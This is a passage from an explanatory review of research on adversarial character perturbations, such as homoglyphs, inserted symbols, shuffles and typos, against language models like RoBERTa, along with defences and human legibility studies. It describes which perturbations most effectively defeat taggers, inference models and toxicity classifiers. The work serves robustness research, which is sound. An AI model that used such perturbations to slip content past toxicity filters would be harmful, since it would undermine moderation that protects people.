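| 0.8 | 42% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 1% |

SELMo's low figures mean that, under heavy perturbation, almost any normal English sentence was closer to the original than the altered version was. VELMo matched altered sentences to their originals much better, but it also failed in most cases at p = 0.8.

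This advantage didn't carry over to all the tasks. Visual embeddings alone considerably improved letter-to-sound conversion, where the model received them directly, but slightly lowered the scores for tagging and chunking. Eger and colleagues suggest that ELMo's further layers weaken the visual signal before it reaches the tagger.

Adversarial training worked better for those two tasks. The researchers altered the training text at p = 0.2 with substitutes from the pixel set, so most of the substitutes in the test were new to the model. At p = 0.5, this raised the relative score for chunking by 17 percentage points and for tagging by about 12. It didn't help letter-to-sound conversion against the description set. Training with random substitutes also improved robustness, though less than training with look-alikes, so part of the benefit comes from getting a model used to damaged input.

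Combining the two defences always worked better than using either alone. For tagging at p = 0.5, the gain rose to about 20 points, even though visual embeddings alone had slightly lowered performance. The model apparently needed training on perturbed text before it could use the visual embeddings. Even with both defences, chunking at p = 0.9 reached less than 60 per cent of its score on clean text.

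### Mapping characters back

A simpler defence is a rule that replaces every non-standard character with the most similar English letter or punctuation mark before the text reaches the model. This nearly undid the easy accents at every level of p, because an accented letter still looks most like its plain form. It slightly lowered scores on clean text, which contains some genuine foreign characters.

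Against the description set, the rule worked less well than adversarial training combined with visual embeddings, except in toxic-comment classification. This is unsurprising because the rule picks the closest shape, and many substitutes in that set have the wrong shape. The rule's success against accents is also weak evidence of how well a model reads, because the model receives almost normal text.

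Software can reverse some substitutions without comparing images, through a procedure called normalisation that converts equivalent characters to a single form. *Data interference* explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing what should always look the same, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that have the same abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a full-width "Ａ" and an ordinary "A".

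Altıntaş and colleagues asked models questions in styled letters, including full-width, double-struck and circled ones. The model with GPT-2's tokeniser lost 60 per cent of its clean accuracy on average, the one with GPT-4o's lost 62 per cent, and ByT5, which works on bytes, lost 58 per cent. The model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 9 per cent because that tokeniser normalises the characters first.

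Normalisation doesn't convert Cyrillic "а" to Latin "a", because it is a separate letter and not equivalent in either sense. The Unicode Consortium publishes guidance on detecting confusable characters and mixtures of scripts. Its list maps about 6,565 characters to their look-alikes, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list is meant for detecting suspicious text rather than rewriting it. Automatic replacement would corrupt genuine Russian, just as VIPER's rule corrupted genuine foreign characters in English.

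Recent language models can recognise some homoglyphs without a separate correction step. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of altered exam questions, reports that popular models often identify the substitute and restore the original character, but still miss some substitutes that people can read easily. The researchers looked for characters that the models failed to recognise, so their examples don't show how common these failures are.

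## How well people read the perturbed text

Zéroe's selection rule requires that people can read the perturbed text, but Eger and Benz did not test this themselves. They inferred it from earlier research, most of which studied milder changes than the benchmark makes. For look-alike characters, they could cite a test of readers from the VIPER study, but they chose Zéroe's look-alikes by a different method.

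The direct evidence comes from two studies in which people restored perturbed sentences and from a large collection of judgements about single words. In all three, readers did not see the original text, so they could not use it to work out the perturbed version.

### Restoring sentences with look-alikes

Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students, all native or near-native speakers of English, to type out the original version of each sentence they saw. The sentences came in four forms:

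- unaltered
- with substitutes from VIPER's pixel set, at p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8
- with substitutes from the description set, at the same four levels
- with easy accents, at p = 0.4 and 0.8

Each condition had between 60 and 120 sentences, and no annotator saw more than 20 from any one condition. The error rate was the edit distance between the annotator's answer and the original sentence, divided by the length of the longer of the two. An answer with three wrong letters in a 60-character sentence has an error rate of 5 per cent.

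Even at p = 0.8, people recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average, whichever set the substitutes came from. Some of those characters had never changed, but even if every mistake fell on a replaced character, people would have recovered about nine in ten of the replaced ones.

A 7 per cent error rate can still affect the meaning. In the 62-character test sentence "The stock recovered somewhat to finish 1 1/4 lower at 26 1/4 .", it would mean about four wrong characters, which could be four harmless slips or one misread word. A single wrong digit would barely raise the error rate but could make the reader report the wrong share price.

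The researchers also found that people exactly restored 75 per cent of sentences with easy accents, but exactly copied only 72.5 per cent of unaltered sentences. The errors in the unaltered sentences were copying mistakes, typically misspellings or the wrong type of quotation mark, and a single mistake made a sentence count as wrong. There were at most 120 unaltered sentences, so the difference of 2.5 points amounts to no more than three sentences and does not show that accents help.

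The error rate, which counts wrong characters, was slightly higher for easy accents than for clean text, the opposite of the order on the other measure. Eger and colleagues suggest this is because the accented sentences happened to include more quotation marks. That could also explain why the two measures disagree, since a mistyped pair of quotation marks adds at least two wrong characters but makes only one sentence wrong.

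Copying mistakes affect both conditions, so it is fairer to judge people by the relative score that the benchmarks use for models. For exact restoration of accented text, this score is 75 / 72.5, or about 1.03, so there is no measurable loss.

People made more mistakes with the description set than with accents, whereas the 2019 models did about equally badly with both. This difference is better evidence than the overall gap between people and models. The people restored sentences while the models did other tasks, such as tagging words, so their scores are hard to compare, but each group's results show which substitutes were harder for that group.

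### Restoring other perturbations

Keller and colleagues tested people on a wider range of perturbations, using short sentences from a collection designed for measuring similarity in meaning. They recruited 27 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The researchers took 40 sentences from each of nine perturbed scenarios and 40 unaltered sentences. Four people restored each sentence, for a total of 1,600 restorations. Each participant saw three worked examples, then restored about 60 sentences from a random mix of scenarios, never seeing the same sentence twice. Mixing the scenarios made the task harder in one respect, because readers could not get used to one kind of perturbation.

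The study used the same three measures for people and software: the share of sentences restored perfectly, the remaining edit distance and MoverScore. All three ignored capitalization. Keller and colleagues plot the human scores in a chart and give exact figures by perturbation only for the software, so their main findings about people are comparisons with BERT-Defense:

| Text | How people did |
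|---|---|
| All perturbed sentences | slightly better than BERT-Defense without knowledge of the perturbation type, and about as well as the version with special rules |
| Phonetic respelling | better than BERT-Defense |
| Full shuffle | had a hard time |
| Unaltered | made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense |

People had difficulty reading fully shuffled words, as Eger and Benz expected. The phonetic result, which comes from Keller and colleagues' stronger generator, is harder to interpret because BERT-Defense restored phonetic text poorly. People could do better than BERT-Defense and still miss much of the original.

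One of the failures that Keller and colleagues print shows what can go wrong under heavy perturbation. The sentence had been through two rounds of randomly chosen perturbations, each at p = 0.6:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | china gives us regulators access to audit records |
| Perturbed | hainc gcive us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo |
| One person's restoration | hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder |

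The perturbed text still contains most of the original letters. "Hainc" is an anagram of "china", and "tufai" contains every letter of "audit" except the "d". The participant restored four of the eight words but lost most of the meaning, including China, the audit and the records. Six of the eight words had changed, which is close to the target share at Zéroe's high level. The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure, so it does not show how often readers misread text this badly.

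The averages are also imprecise. The 160 restorations in a scenario were not independent, because four people worked on each sentence and some sentences are harder than others. If half of the restorations were perfect, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points if they were independent, and about 15 points if all four people always succeeded or failed together.

The participants included 20 native and seven non-native speakers, and the two groups' edit distances did not differ significantly. With so few non-native speakers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

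Participants spent an average of 44 minutes on the task and earned an average of $3.56 including bonuses, or about $4.90 an hour. The bonuses rewarded accuracy, but the low pay may have contributed to the copying mistakes. Human performance was not an upper bound here, even on unaltered text, although Keller and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as one. Software that matches these crowd workers therefore does not necessarily read as well as a careful person.

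### Judging whether single words are legible

The largest set of human judgements concerns look-alike characters. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues collected 30,320 judgements for the LEGIT dataset, described in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023). They replaced some or all of the letters in each of 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. They varied the share of letters replaced and how far down a list of similar-looking characters the substitutes came.

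Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side. They clicked on the more legible one, or chose "equally legible" or "both unclear". The researchers discarded the work of annotators who did badly on check questions, which left 150 people.

Later rounds used pairs with more similar settings to make the choice harder. Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1 per cent of pairs, and at least two agreed on 92.7 per cent. The first figure is more convincing, because three people choosing at random among four answers would all agree only about 6 per cent of the time, while at least two would agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

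Seth and colleagues also used these judgements to test whether the amount of change predicts legibility. They compared a simple statistical model given only the two settings with a model given images of the original and altered words. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of "legible" predictions that were correct with the share of legible words that the model identified.

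| Words tested | Settings only | Images of the words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| More than 40% of letters replaced | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The settings predicted legibility poorly, especially for heavily altered words, because legibility depends on which letters change and what replaces them. This is a problem for any benchmark that controls readability with a single number such as p. At the same value, one word may be easy to read and another impossible, and a model's average score combines results on both. A legibility model could remove unreadable words before a test, but it would also make mistakes.

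The share of altered words that people can read is harder to estimate. Seth and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of legible words in the test set, 51 and 68 per cent, and the scores of their main models imply about 70. None of these is a good estimate for look-alikes in general, because the dataset favours legible words. When an annotator preferred one version of a word, the dataset included that version as legible and omitted the other, since the choice did not show whether the annotator could read the omitted one.

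Seth and colleagues call their results a lower bound on legibility, because readers can often use the rest of the sentence to work out a word that looks unreadable on its own. But the annotators never had to write down what they had read, so some "legible" words may have been misreadings. Their example is "ban" as an altered version of "man", which someone who doesn't know the original would find legible but misread. They left out three-letter words because this happens often with them, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

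The researchers also describe text altered heavily with VIPER's description set as very hard to read. This need not contradict the 93 per cent recovery rate, because the two claims rest on different evidence. The printed example has every letter replaced, whereas at p = 0.8 an average of one letter in five stays unchanged, which helps the reader. The researchers were also giving their own impression, while Eger and colleagues measured what readers could restore.

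Text that people can read may still be especially hard for a model. The researchers asked GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, to recover 1,000 altered words that annotators had judged legible. It did worse on these than on the same words altered with the description set, which does not guarantee legibility.

Easy accents had almost no effect on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on BERT, because BERT's tokeniser turned nearly all the accented letters back into plain ones. Accents were the easier perturbation for this classifier, as they were for people. The contrast Eger and colleagues found in 2019 therefore holds for the models they tested but not for every model without visual information.

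### Comparing people with models

Each of the three studies leaves out something that the others include:

| | VIPER study | Keller and colleagues | LEGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 27 | 150 |
| Material | sentences | sentences | single words |
| Task | type the original | type the original | choose the more legible version |
| Confirms that people read the right word | yes | yes | no |
| Average time | not reported | about 44 seconds per sentence | about 2 seconds per pair |

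The times matter because people can decipher text that is not easy to read. Rayner and colleagues' students read normal text at 255 words per minute, or about 2.4 seconds for a ten-word sentence. Keller and colleagues' participants took much longer, but their 44 seconds included typing and a share of the instructions, so it is unclear how long they spent working out the words. Neither restoration study reports a time limit, and a participant who worked out "tufai" slowly would have received the same credit as one who recognised it at once.

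LEGIT's annotators made quick decisions, which is closer to ordinary reading, but the dataset does not record whether they read the words correctly. Showing people each sentence briefly and then asking what it meant would measure both speed and accuracy. The eye-tracking experiments were similar but mostly used milder perturbations.

The levels of perturbation in the human and model tests don't match either. Keller and colleagues used p = 0.3 for every single perturbation except phonetic respelling, while Eger and Benz tested models at up to 0.8. For Zéroe's look-alikes, where the share of changed letters is p², p = 0.8 changes about seven times as many letters as p = 0.3. The human results are therefore most useful for judging models at Zéroe's low level, and to some extent at its middle level. Only look-alikes have a restoration test at p = 0.8, and it used VIPER's substitutes, not Zéroe's.

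People also did different tasks from the models. Eger and colleagues asked people to restore the original text because labelling parts of speech would have required trained annotators. Keller and colleagues add that restoration is the stricter test, since a classifier may find the right answer even when part of the text is missing. Someone who recognises one insult in a garbled comment can label it as toxic without being able to write out the rest. Restoration scores may therefore underestimate how well people would do at detecting toxicity. Misreading a word is more likely to matter when judging whether one sentence contradicts another, because the answer can depend on a single word.

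People and models also had different preparation. Keller and colleagues' participants saw three worked examples and knew that the text was damaged. A model trained only on clean text has no such warning, but its training included many thousands of labelled examples of the task. A direct comparison would give people and models the same altered texts, question and examples.

### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

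A benchmark scores responses to the perturbed text against the correct answer for the clean text. If the perturbation has changed or destroyed the meaning, that answer may be wrong, and a model can lose marks for a reasonable response.

This assumption can fail badly for synonym attacks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) used human judgements and a probability calculation to check whether altered texts that had fooled BERT kept their original meaning. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the examples from four attacks did not.

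The result does not carry over directly to changes in spelling. A reader who restores "attaks" recovers the original word, but a reader who sees a wrong synonym cannot tell that it replaced another word. Some spelling changes, such as truncation, can also produce a different word. The error rates from the restoration studies include the resulting mistakes but do not show how many would change the correct label.

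HateCheck avoided this problem by having annotators label the altered texts. This would also work for Zéroe's tasks, but annotators would need to check each perturbation at each level, because a text that people label correctly at p = 0.2 may be meaningless at 0.8.

Some recent work still only asserts that people can read the text, or relies on the researchers' own judgement. One of the changes in *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text while keeping its meaning, heavily abbreviates words and is described with the phrase "Humans still read it". Another uses a control character that makes text appear reversed in many programs, which few people could read at normal speed.

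In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, the researchers selected substitutes more carefully, rejecting some versions of "7" that looked too different from the digit. They asked the models whether they recognised a substitute, but judged readability by eye themselves.

Claims that models now match people also need measured human scores. In a summary of earlier research, Sperduti and Moreo describe GPT-4 as approaching human resilience to misspellings, but they give no human score for comparison. Such a score would apply only to the kinds and levels of perturbation that people had read. A model that matches people on ordinary misspellings, for example, may still be worse than they are at reading text with the vowels removed.

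## What the perturbations did to RoBERTa

In their December 2020 paper on Zéroe, Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa, which they called the field's "current workhorse". RoBERTa is now several generations old, so its scores are not a guide to how current models would perform.

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text, 160 gigabytes instead of 16. It keeps BERT's basic design and main training exercise, filling in tokens missing from a passage. Such a model then needs further training on labelled examples of a particular task. In the main experiment, Eger and Benz used clean examples for this step and perturbed only the test texts.

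### Three tasks on three scales

In part-of-speech tagging, the model gives each word one of 17 grammatical labels. In toxic-comment classification, it marks online comments with labels such as "insult" or "threat".

The remaining task is to judge how two sentences relate, using the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", and a caption about a race car in front of a crowd contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road".

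| Task | Training texts | Test texts | Measure | Clean score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 13,000 | 2,000 | accuracy | 96.65% | about 16% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 10,000 | accuracy | 90.41% | about 33% |
| Toxic comments | 560,000 | 234,000 | AUCROC | 0.93 | 0.50 |

For tagging and SNLI, the chance level is the score for always giving the most common label. AUCROC is the measure from the VIPER experiments, the probability that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. (Eger and Benz also give the clean tagging score as 96.95, but 96.65 is the figure in their detailed results.)

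On clean SNLI pairs, RoBERTa matched the consensus label about as often as individual annotators did, which Bowman and colleagues measured at 89.0 per cent. Its score on toxic comments is less impressive. The best entry in the competition that supplied the data scored 0.988, and the RoBERTa models that Eger and Benz later trained on perturbed comments scored 0.96 to 0.98 on clean ones.

The relative score, s*(p) = s(p) / s(0), puts the three tasks on a common scale. Look-alike characters at p = 0.2 lowered SNLI accuracy from 90.41 to 53.07 per cent, so

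s*(0.2) = 53.07 / 90.41 = 0.59.

Accuracy fell by 37 percentage points. Eger and Benz describe this as a loss of more than 40 points because they measure it on the relative scale.

Relative scores are not quite comparable across tasks, because guessing gives a relative score of about 0.17 on tagging, 0.37 on SNLI and 0.54 on toxic comments. At 0.54, a tagger still gets about half of its labels right, but a toxicity classifier does no better than guessing.

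### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent for tagging and SNLI, and AUCROC for toxic comments. Low means p = 0.2 and high means p = 0.8.

| Perturbation | Tagging, low | Tagging, high | SNLI, low | SNLI, high | Toxic, low | Toxic, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65 | 96.65 | 90.41 | 90.41 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Look-alikes | 80.52 | 22.44 | 53.07 | 34.37 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Inserted symbols | 81.42 | 18.15 | 75.97 | 34.70 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
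| Full shuffle | 82.14 | 40.47 | 70.35 | 38.35 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Disemvowelling | 85.24 | 44.69 | 72.24 | 41.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Keyboard typos | 85.06 | 40.99 | 76.93 | 44.16 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Inner shuffle | 85.96 | 67.95 | 67.70 | 51.55 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Natural errors | 85.34 | 50.06 | 78.43 | 56.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Joined words | – | – | 86.08 | 69.14 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truncation | 88.57 | 75.11 | 79.83 | 72.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
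| Phonetic | 90.62 | 88.95 | 87.40 | 82.80 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Eger and Benz rank the perturbations by their damage at the high level. Look-alikes and inserted symbols are the two most damaging on every task, full shuffling comes third, and phonetic respelling comes last.

At the low level, look-alikes still do the most damage on every task, but inserted symbols drop to fifth on SNLI, behind both shuffles and disemvowelling. Eger and Benz say that the top two, look-alikes and inserted symbols, are also effective at the low level, but for inserted symbols that is true only on tagging.

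Inner shuffling also harmed RoBERTa more than full shuffling on SNLI at the low level, although it scrambles each word less. This may be because some of the words changed by full shuffling can be short ones like "of" and "is", while inner shuffling only works on longer words, which usually matter more to the meaning.

Some perturbations did little further damage beyond the middle level. Inner shuffling lowered tagging accuracy by 10.7 points at p = 0.2, 26.1 at p = 0.5 and only 28.7 at p = 0.8, probably because no more words were long enough to shuffle. If 56 per cent of the words have at least four letters, as in the British National Corpus, a program that kept altering words until it reached its target would alter 20, 50 and 56 per cent of all words. The losses are almost exactly proportional to those shares. Under the published procedure, with one coin flip per word, the shares would be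 about 11, 28 and 45 per cent, and the damage should have kept growing. The test texts may therefore contain more altered words than the procedure implies.

### Did the scores fall below chance?

Eger and Benz write, apparently about SNLI, that performance under look-alikes fell below chance when p was high. Their detailed results support this only for toxic comments, where the score was 0.48 and chance was 0.50.

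RoBERTa was in effect guessing on both SNLI and toxic comment detection. On SNLI it scored 34.37 per cent, slightly above the 33 per cent that Eger and Benz give as the baseline. With 10,000 test pairs, a guessing model's score could easily vary by almost a point in either direction, so there is no reason to think RoBERTa was still extracting anything useful. Its score of 0.48 on toxic comments is also too close to 0.50 to suggest that it systematically mistook harmless comments for toxic ones.

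Inserted symbols reduced SNLI accuracy to much the same level, 34.70 per cent. They reduced tagging to 18.15 per cent, the lowest score on that task and about two points above what a tagger would get by giving every word the most common label.

### Unknown characters and long inputs

Eger and Benz offer a partial explanation for the success of look-alikes and inserted symbols. They say the unfamiliar characters produce many items outside RoBERTa's vocabulary and make the tokeniser split the text into more pieces. The longer input may then exceed the model's maximum length, which cuts off the end of the text.

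The first part needs qualifying, because RoBERTa has no unknown tokens. Liu and colleagues gave it a vocabulary of about 50,000 units built from bytes, which can encode any text. A strange character becomes one or more byte tokens. These will rarely have appeared inside English words during training, so the model has learned little about what the character means there.

Lost endings probably do not explain the SNLI results. RoBERTa accepts up to 512 tokens, and the two sentences of an SNLI pair average 14.1 and 8.3 words and punctuation marks, or 22.4 together. Even if each of these had five letters and every letter became three byte tokens, the average pair would have 22.4 × 5 × 3 = 336 tokens, which would still fit unless the experiment's settings imposed a much lower limit. Some long toxic comments, however, could well have lost their endings.

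That leaves the splitting itself. "Attacks" may be a single familiar token, but "at:ta:ck:s" has to become several, with colons between them.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, provide some indirect support. They asked whether a model has more trouble ignoring a perturbation if it can easily learn to detect it. Their test of how easily a model detects a perturbation has three steps:

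1. Give each text in a collection a random label, 0 or 1, so that its content is useless for predicting the label.
2. Perturb some of the texts labelled 1 and none of those labelled 0.
3. Train a model to predict the labels, then measure how much better it does on perturbed texts than on the same texts unaltered.

Any advantage on the perturbed texts must come from detecting the perturbation. The researchers varied the share of perturbed texts from 0.1 to 100 per cent and combined the results into one score. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 2.16 for digits in place of letters and 1.92 for look-alike characters, compared with 1.44 for added or missing spaces and 1.37 for keyboard typos.

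In tests of eight perturbations on four models, the perturbations that were easier to detect did more damage to models that had not trained on them. The rank correlation between ease of detection and robustness ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 across datasets. Zhang and colleagues think look-alikes and digits are easy to detect because they strongly affect tokenisation. Changes to spaces may affect it less, or may already have been common in the models' training text.

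They did not test this explanation separately, and their perturbations also differ in size. In their example sentence, the typo perturbation changes one letter, while the digit perturbation changes 16. A larger change is likely to affect the model more, regardless of how it alters the tokens.

### Joined words and toxic comments

Eger and Benz attribute the small effect of joined words to the tokeniser, which can sometimes separate them again. But the perturbation also makes very few changes. If the chance of deleting a space keeps shrinking through the sentence, as the rule literally requires, a pair of sentences loses fewer than eight spaces on average, even at the high level. Truncation can remove up to 18 letters from an average pair, yet accuracy was slightly higher with truncation (72.02 per cent) than with joined words (69.14 per cent). Joining words may therefore not be so mild relative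 to the number of changes it makes.

RoBERTa held up better on toxic-comment classification than on SNLI under most perturbations. Eger and Benz suggest that joined words, keyboard typos and natural errors did less harm there because online comments already contain many of them, so the model had seen similar text in training.

The raw scores can't settle this, since AUCROC has a higher chance level. A fairer comparison is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that each perturbation removed:

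share lost = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − chance level)

For keyboard typos on SNLI at the high level, this is (90.41 − 44.16) / (90.41 − 33.33), or 81 per cent.

| Perturbation, high level | Share lost on SNLI | Share lost on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 60% | 7% |
| Joined words | 37% | 5% |
| Keyboard typos | 81% | 21% |
| Inner shuffle | 68% | 26% |
| Disemvowelling | 87% | 33% |
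| Truncation | 32% | 23% |

Eger and Benz expected to find the perturbations in the first three rows in ordinary comments, and these rows show the largest relative difference between the tasks. This fits their explanation, although they did not count how often such errors occur in the comments.

Familiarity can't fully explain the difference, because inner shuffling, which few commenters produce by accident, also did much less damage to toxic-comment classification. One intact insult may be enough to identify a toxic comment, whereas a single unreadable word in an SNLI pair can hide the contradiction. Truncation is harder to explain, because it removes only one letter per word but did almost as much damage as inner shuffling on toxic comments.

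### How much of the ranking is dose

Eger and Benz plotted the relative scores against the edit distance between the clean and perturbed test texts. They saw a clear linear trend and concluded that a successful attacker mainly needs to change many characters. They gave no correlation or other measure of how closely the points follow the line.

As a rough check, the table lists the relative scores on SNLI beside the expected number of edits in the idealised sentence of ten five-letter words used earlier to illustrate p and φ.

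| Perturbation | Edits, low | s*, low | Edits, middle | s*, middle | Edits, high | s*, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 2 | 0.59 | 12.5 | 0.39 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Inserted symbols | 1.6 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.58 | 25.6 | 0.38 |
| Truncation | 2 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.80 |

More edits do more damage in every row, and part of the ranking at the high level clearly comes from the amount of change.

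The kind of change matters too. Two look-alike characters lowered RoBERTa's relative score to 0.59, while two missing letters lowered it only to 0.88. Ten inserted symbols lowered it to 0.58, and eight missing letters to 0.80.

These edit counts assume that the program followed its published rules, which it may not have done. Under those rules, look-alikes at the low level should alter about 13 per cent of five-letter words, yet tagging accuracy fell by 16 points. Either the damage spread to the labels of neighbouring words, or the program changed more words than it should have. Even if it altered the full 20 per cent, look-alikes lowered tagging accuracy by twice as much as truncation, which lowered it by 8 points.

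Accuracy on SNLI also does not fall in a straight line as look-alike edits increase. The first two edits account for about two-thirds of the total drop in accuracy. At the middle level, RoBERTa's accuracy was already close to chance, so the almost 20 edits added by raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered it by less than one point.

### Equal edits and equal readability

A test at equal edit distance would set a separate p for each perturbation, so that every version of the test texts differed from the original by, say, 5 per cent of its characters. Any remaining differences in damage would then come from the kind of change. The target would have to be low, because truncation can remove only one letter per word and segmentation can remove only spaces.

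It would still treat all edits alike, although readers do not. Replacing "c" with "ĉ" and replacing "h" with "b" each count as one edit, but only the second can turn one word into another.

Comparing models on equally readable text would be closer to Zéroe's purpose. Researchers would first find the level p of each perturbation at which people can restore, for example, 95 per cent of the words, and then compare models at those levels. If people could restore that many fully shuffled words only at a very low p, full shuffling's third place in the ranking would mean little. Accented letters could stay readable at a high p, so a model that failed there would be failing on text that people read easily.

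Seth and colleagues came close to this for look-alike characters. They took a random sample of 2,000 Wikipedia comments from a collection labelled for toxicity and made two altered versions, one with VIPER's description set and one with their own substitutes. They compared the effect on the Detoxify classifier at equal shares of changed letters. For their own version, they used a model trained on human judgements of legibility to filter out words that people probably couldn't read. The filtered text did more damage, even when only a small share of the letters was changed. The comparison means less at larger shares, where they considered the text from the description set very hard to read.

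The filter makes mistakes: about 91 per cent of the test words it accepted were legible according to human judgements. It also covers only character-for-character replacements, so a comparison that included shuffled, shortened or joined words would need new judgements from readers.

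## What training on simple typos misses

A language model can do well on a typo test and still fail on other text that people can read. This matters because researchers still use typo tests. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares two ways of training language models, measures robustness with four edits from Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton's 2019 work: swapped, dropped, added and mistyped letters. Eger and Benz tested how much typo training helps with other kinds of altered text. They trained RoBERTa on one Zéroe perturbation at a time and tested it on the others.

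### From keyboard typos to other perturbations

Each training set mixed the low, middle and high levels in roughly equal parts. The table shows the SNLI accuracy (in per cent) of the original model, trained on clean text, and of a model trained on keyboard typos.

| Test text | Low, clean training | Low, typo training | High, clean training | High, typo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 76.93 | 86.63 | 44.16 | 79.82 |
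| Disemvowelling | 72.24 | 78.96 | 41.00 | 65.29 |
| Inserted symbols | 75.97 | 83.73 | 34.70 | 48.77 |
| Natural errors | 78.43 | 82.39 | 56.31 | 69.52 |
| Truncation | 79.83 | 86.35 | 72.02 | 83.80 |
| Inner shuffle | 67.70 | 72.23 | 51.55 | 62.72 |
| Full shuffle | 70.35 | 69.46 | 38.35 | 47.77 |
| Joined words | 86.08 | 86.15 | 69.14 | 73.39 |
| Phonetic | 87.40 | 87.50 | 82.80 | 84.74 |
| Look-alikes | 53.07 | 70.65 | 34.37 | 36.04 |

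The retrained model looks fairly robust if it is tested only on heavy keyboard typos, where its accuracy is almost 80 per cent. On heavy look-alikes, its accuracy is still close to chance. Disemvowelled text is between the two: accuracy rose by 24 points but is still well below the 89.17 per cent the same model scored on clean text. The small gain on phonetic text matters less, because the perturbation had lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 8 points.

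Typo training helped less as the amount of look-alike characters increased. It raised accuracy by 17.6 points at the low level, 10.0 at the middle level and 1.7 at the high level. The model probably learned to rely on intact words when a neighbouring word is damaged, though Eger and Benz did not test this. Relying on intact words helps while most of the sentence is intact, but it doesn't teach the model which letter a strange character stands for.

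Training on typos still helped with the nine other perturbations, raising accuracy at the high level by an average of 10 points. Leave-one-out training, in which the model trains on every perturbation except the one it is tested on, raised it by an average of 12 points on the same nine. The difference was largest for inserted symbols, where accuracy was 61.07 per cent with leave-one-out training and 48.77 per cent with typo training.

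### Which perturbations help each other

Eger and Benz see three groups in their results. Training on one member of a group tends to help with the others:

- truncation, disemvowelling, keyboard typos, natural errors, look-alikes and inserted symbols, which mostly remove or replace characters
- inner and full shuffling, which reorder letters
- phonetic respelling, which forms a group of its own

They also describe look-alikes as an outlier, because almost any training helped against them. The groups are based on the tagging results, and the SNLI results do not match them closely. On SNLI, training on full shuffling raised accuracy on heavily disemvowelled text to 69.45 per cent, more than training on keyboard typos did. On tagging, the model did slightly worse on disemvowelled text after the same training. The separate grouping of phonetic respelling may also be weak evidence about the role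 of sound, since the perturbation left many words unchanged.

The average gains across perturbations and levels, in percentage points, were:

| Training data | Tagging | SNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same perturbation as the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All perturbations except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different perturbation | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Eger and Benz call the top row an unrealistic upper bound, because a defender would have to know the attack in advance. For an unknown attack they recommend leave-one-out training, which recovered half as much on SNLI and a quarter as much on tagging.

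The toxic-comment column looks too favourable. Averaging the detailed scores gives gains of about 10, 6 and 6 points, so a mixture of nine perturbations was hardly better than a single different one. Training on any perturbation also raised the score on clean comments from 0.93 to at least 0.96, so about half of the 6-point gain does not come from better handling of perturbed text.

Broad training can also lower accuracy. Leave-one-out training lowered SNLI accuracy on heavily joined words from 69.14 to 62.83 per cent. Full shuffling is the most likely cause in the training mixture, because training on it alone lowered accuracy to 50.94 per cent. A model that has learned to treat every string of letters as one scrambled word may be worse at finding two words in it. Training on keyboard typos, natural errors, truncation or phonetic respelling alone raised accuracy on joined words.

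Another drop is probably an error. On lightly truncated comments, leave-one-out training lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.84, yet every model trained on just one of the other perturbations scored at least 0.94. There is no obvious reason why training on the mixture should do so much worse than training on any one of its parts.

Heavier noise may make better training data. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) trained separate versions of a small code-writing model on three character perturbations, ranked by how much they distort tokens. The version trained on the most distorting perturbation did best on all three test sets, solving between 16.3 and 18.1 per cent of programming problems at the first attempt. That is a low success rate, and the three perturbations cover a much narrower range of character edits than Zéroe's.

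### A corrector built for typos

A developer can correct the text before the model reads it, instead of retraining the model. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* describes an influential corrector that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and how many times each letter appears in between, regardless of order. "Problem" and "pbolrem" therefore have the same representation. A neural network reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position.

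Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained the network on film reviews whose words they had damaged with their four edits. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words. For words it doesn't recognise, they tried leaving the word unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

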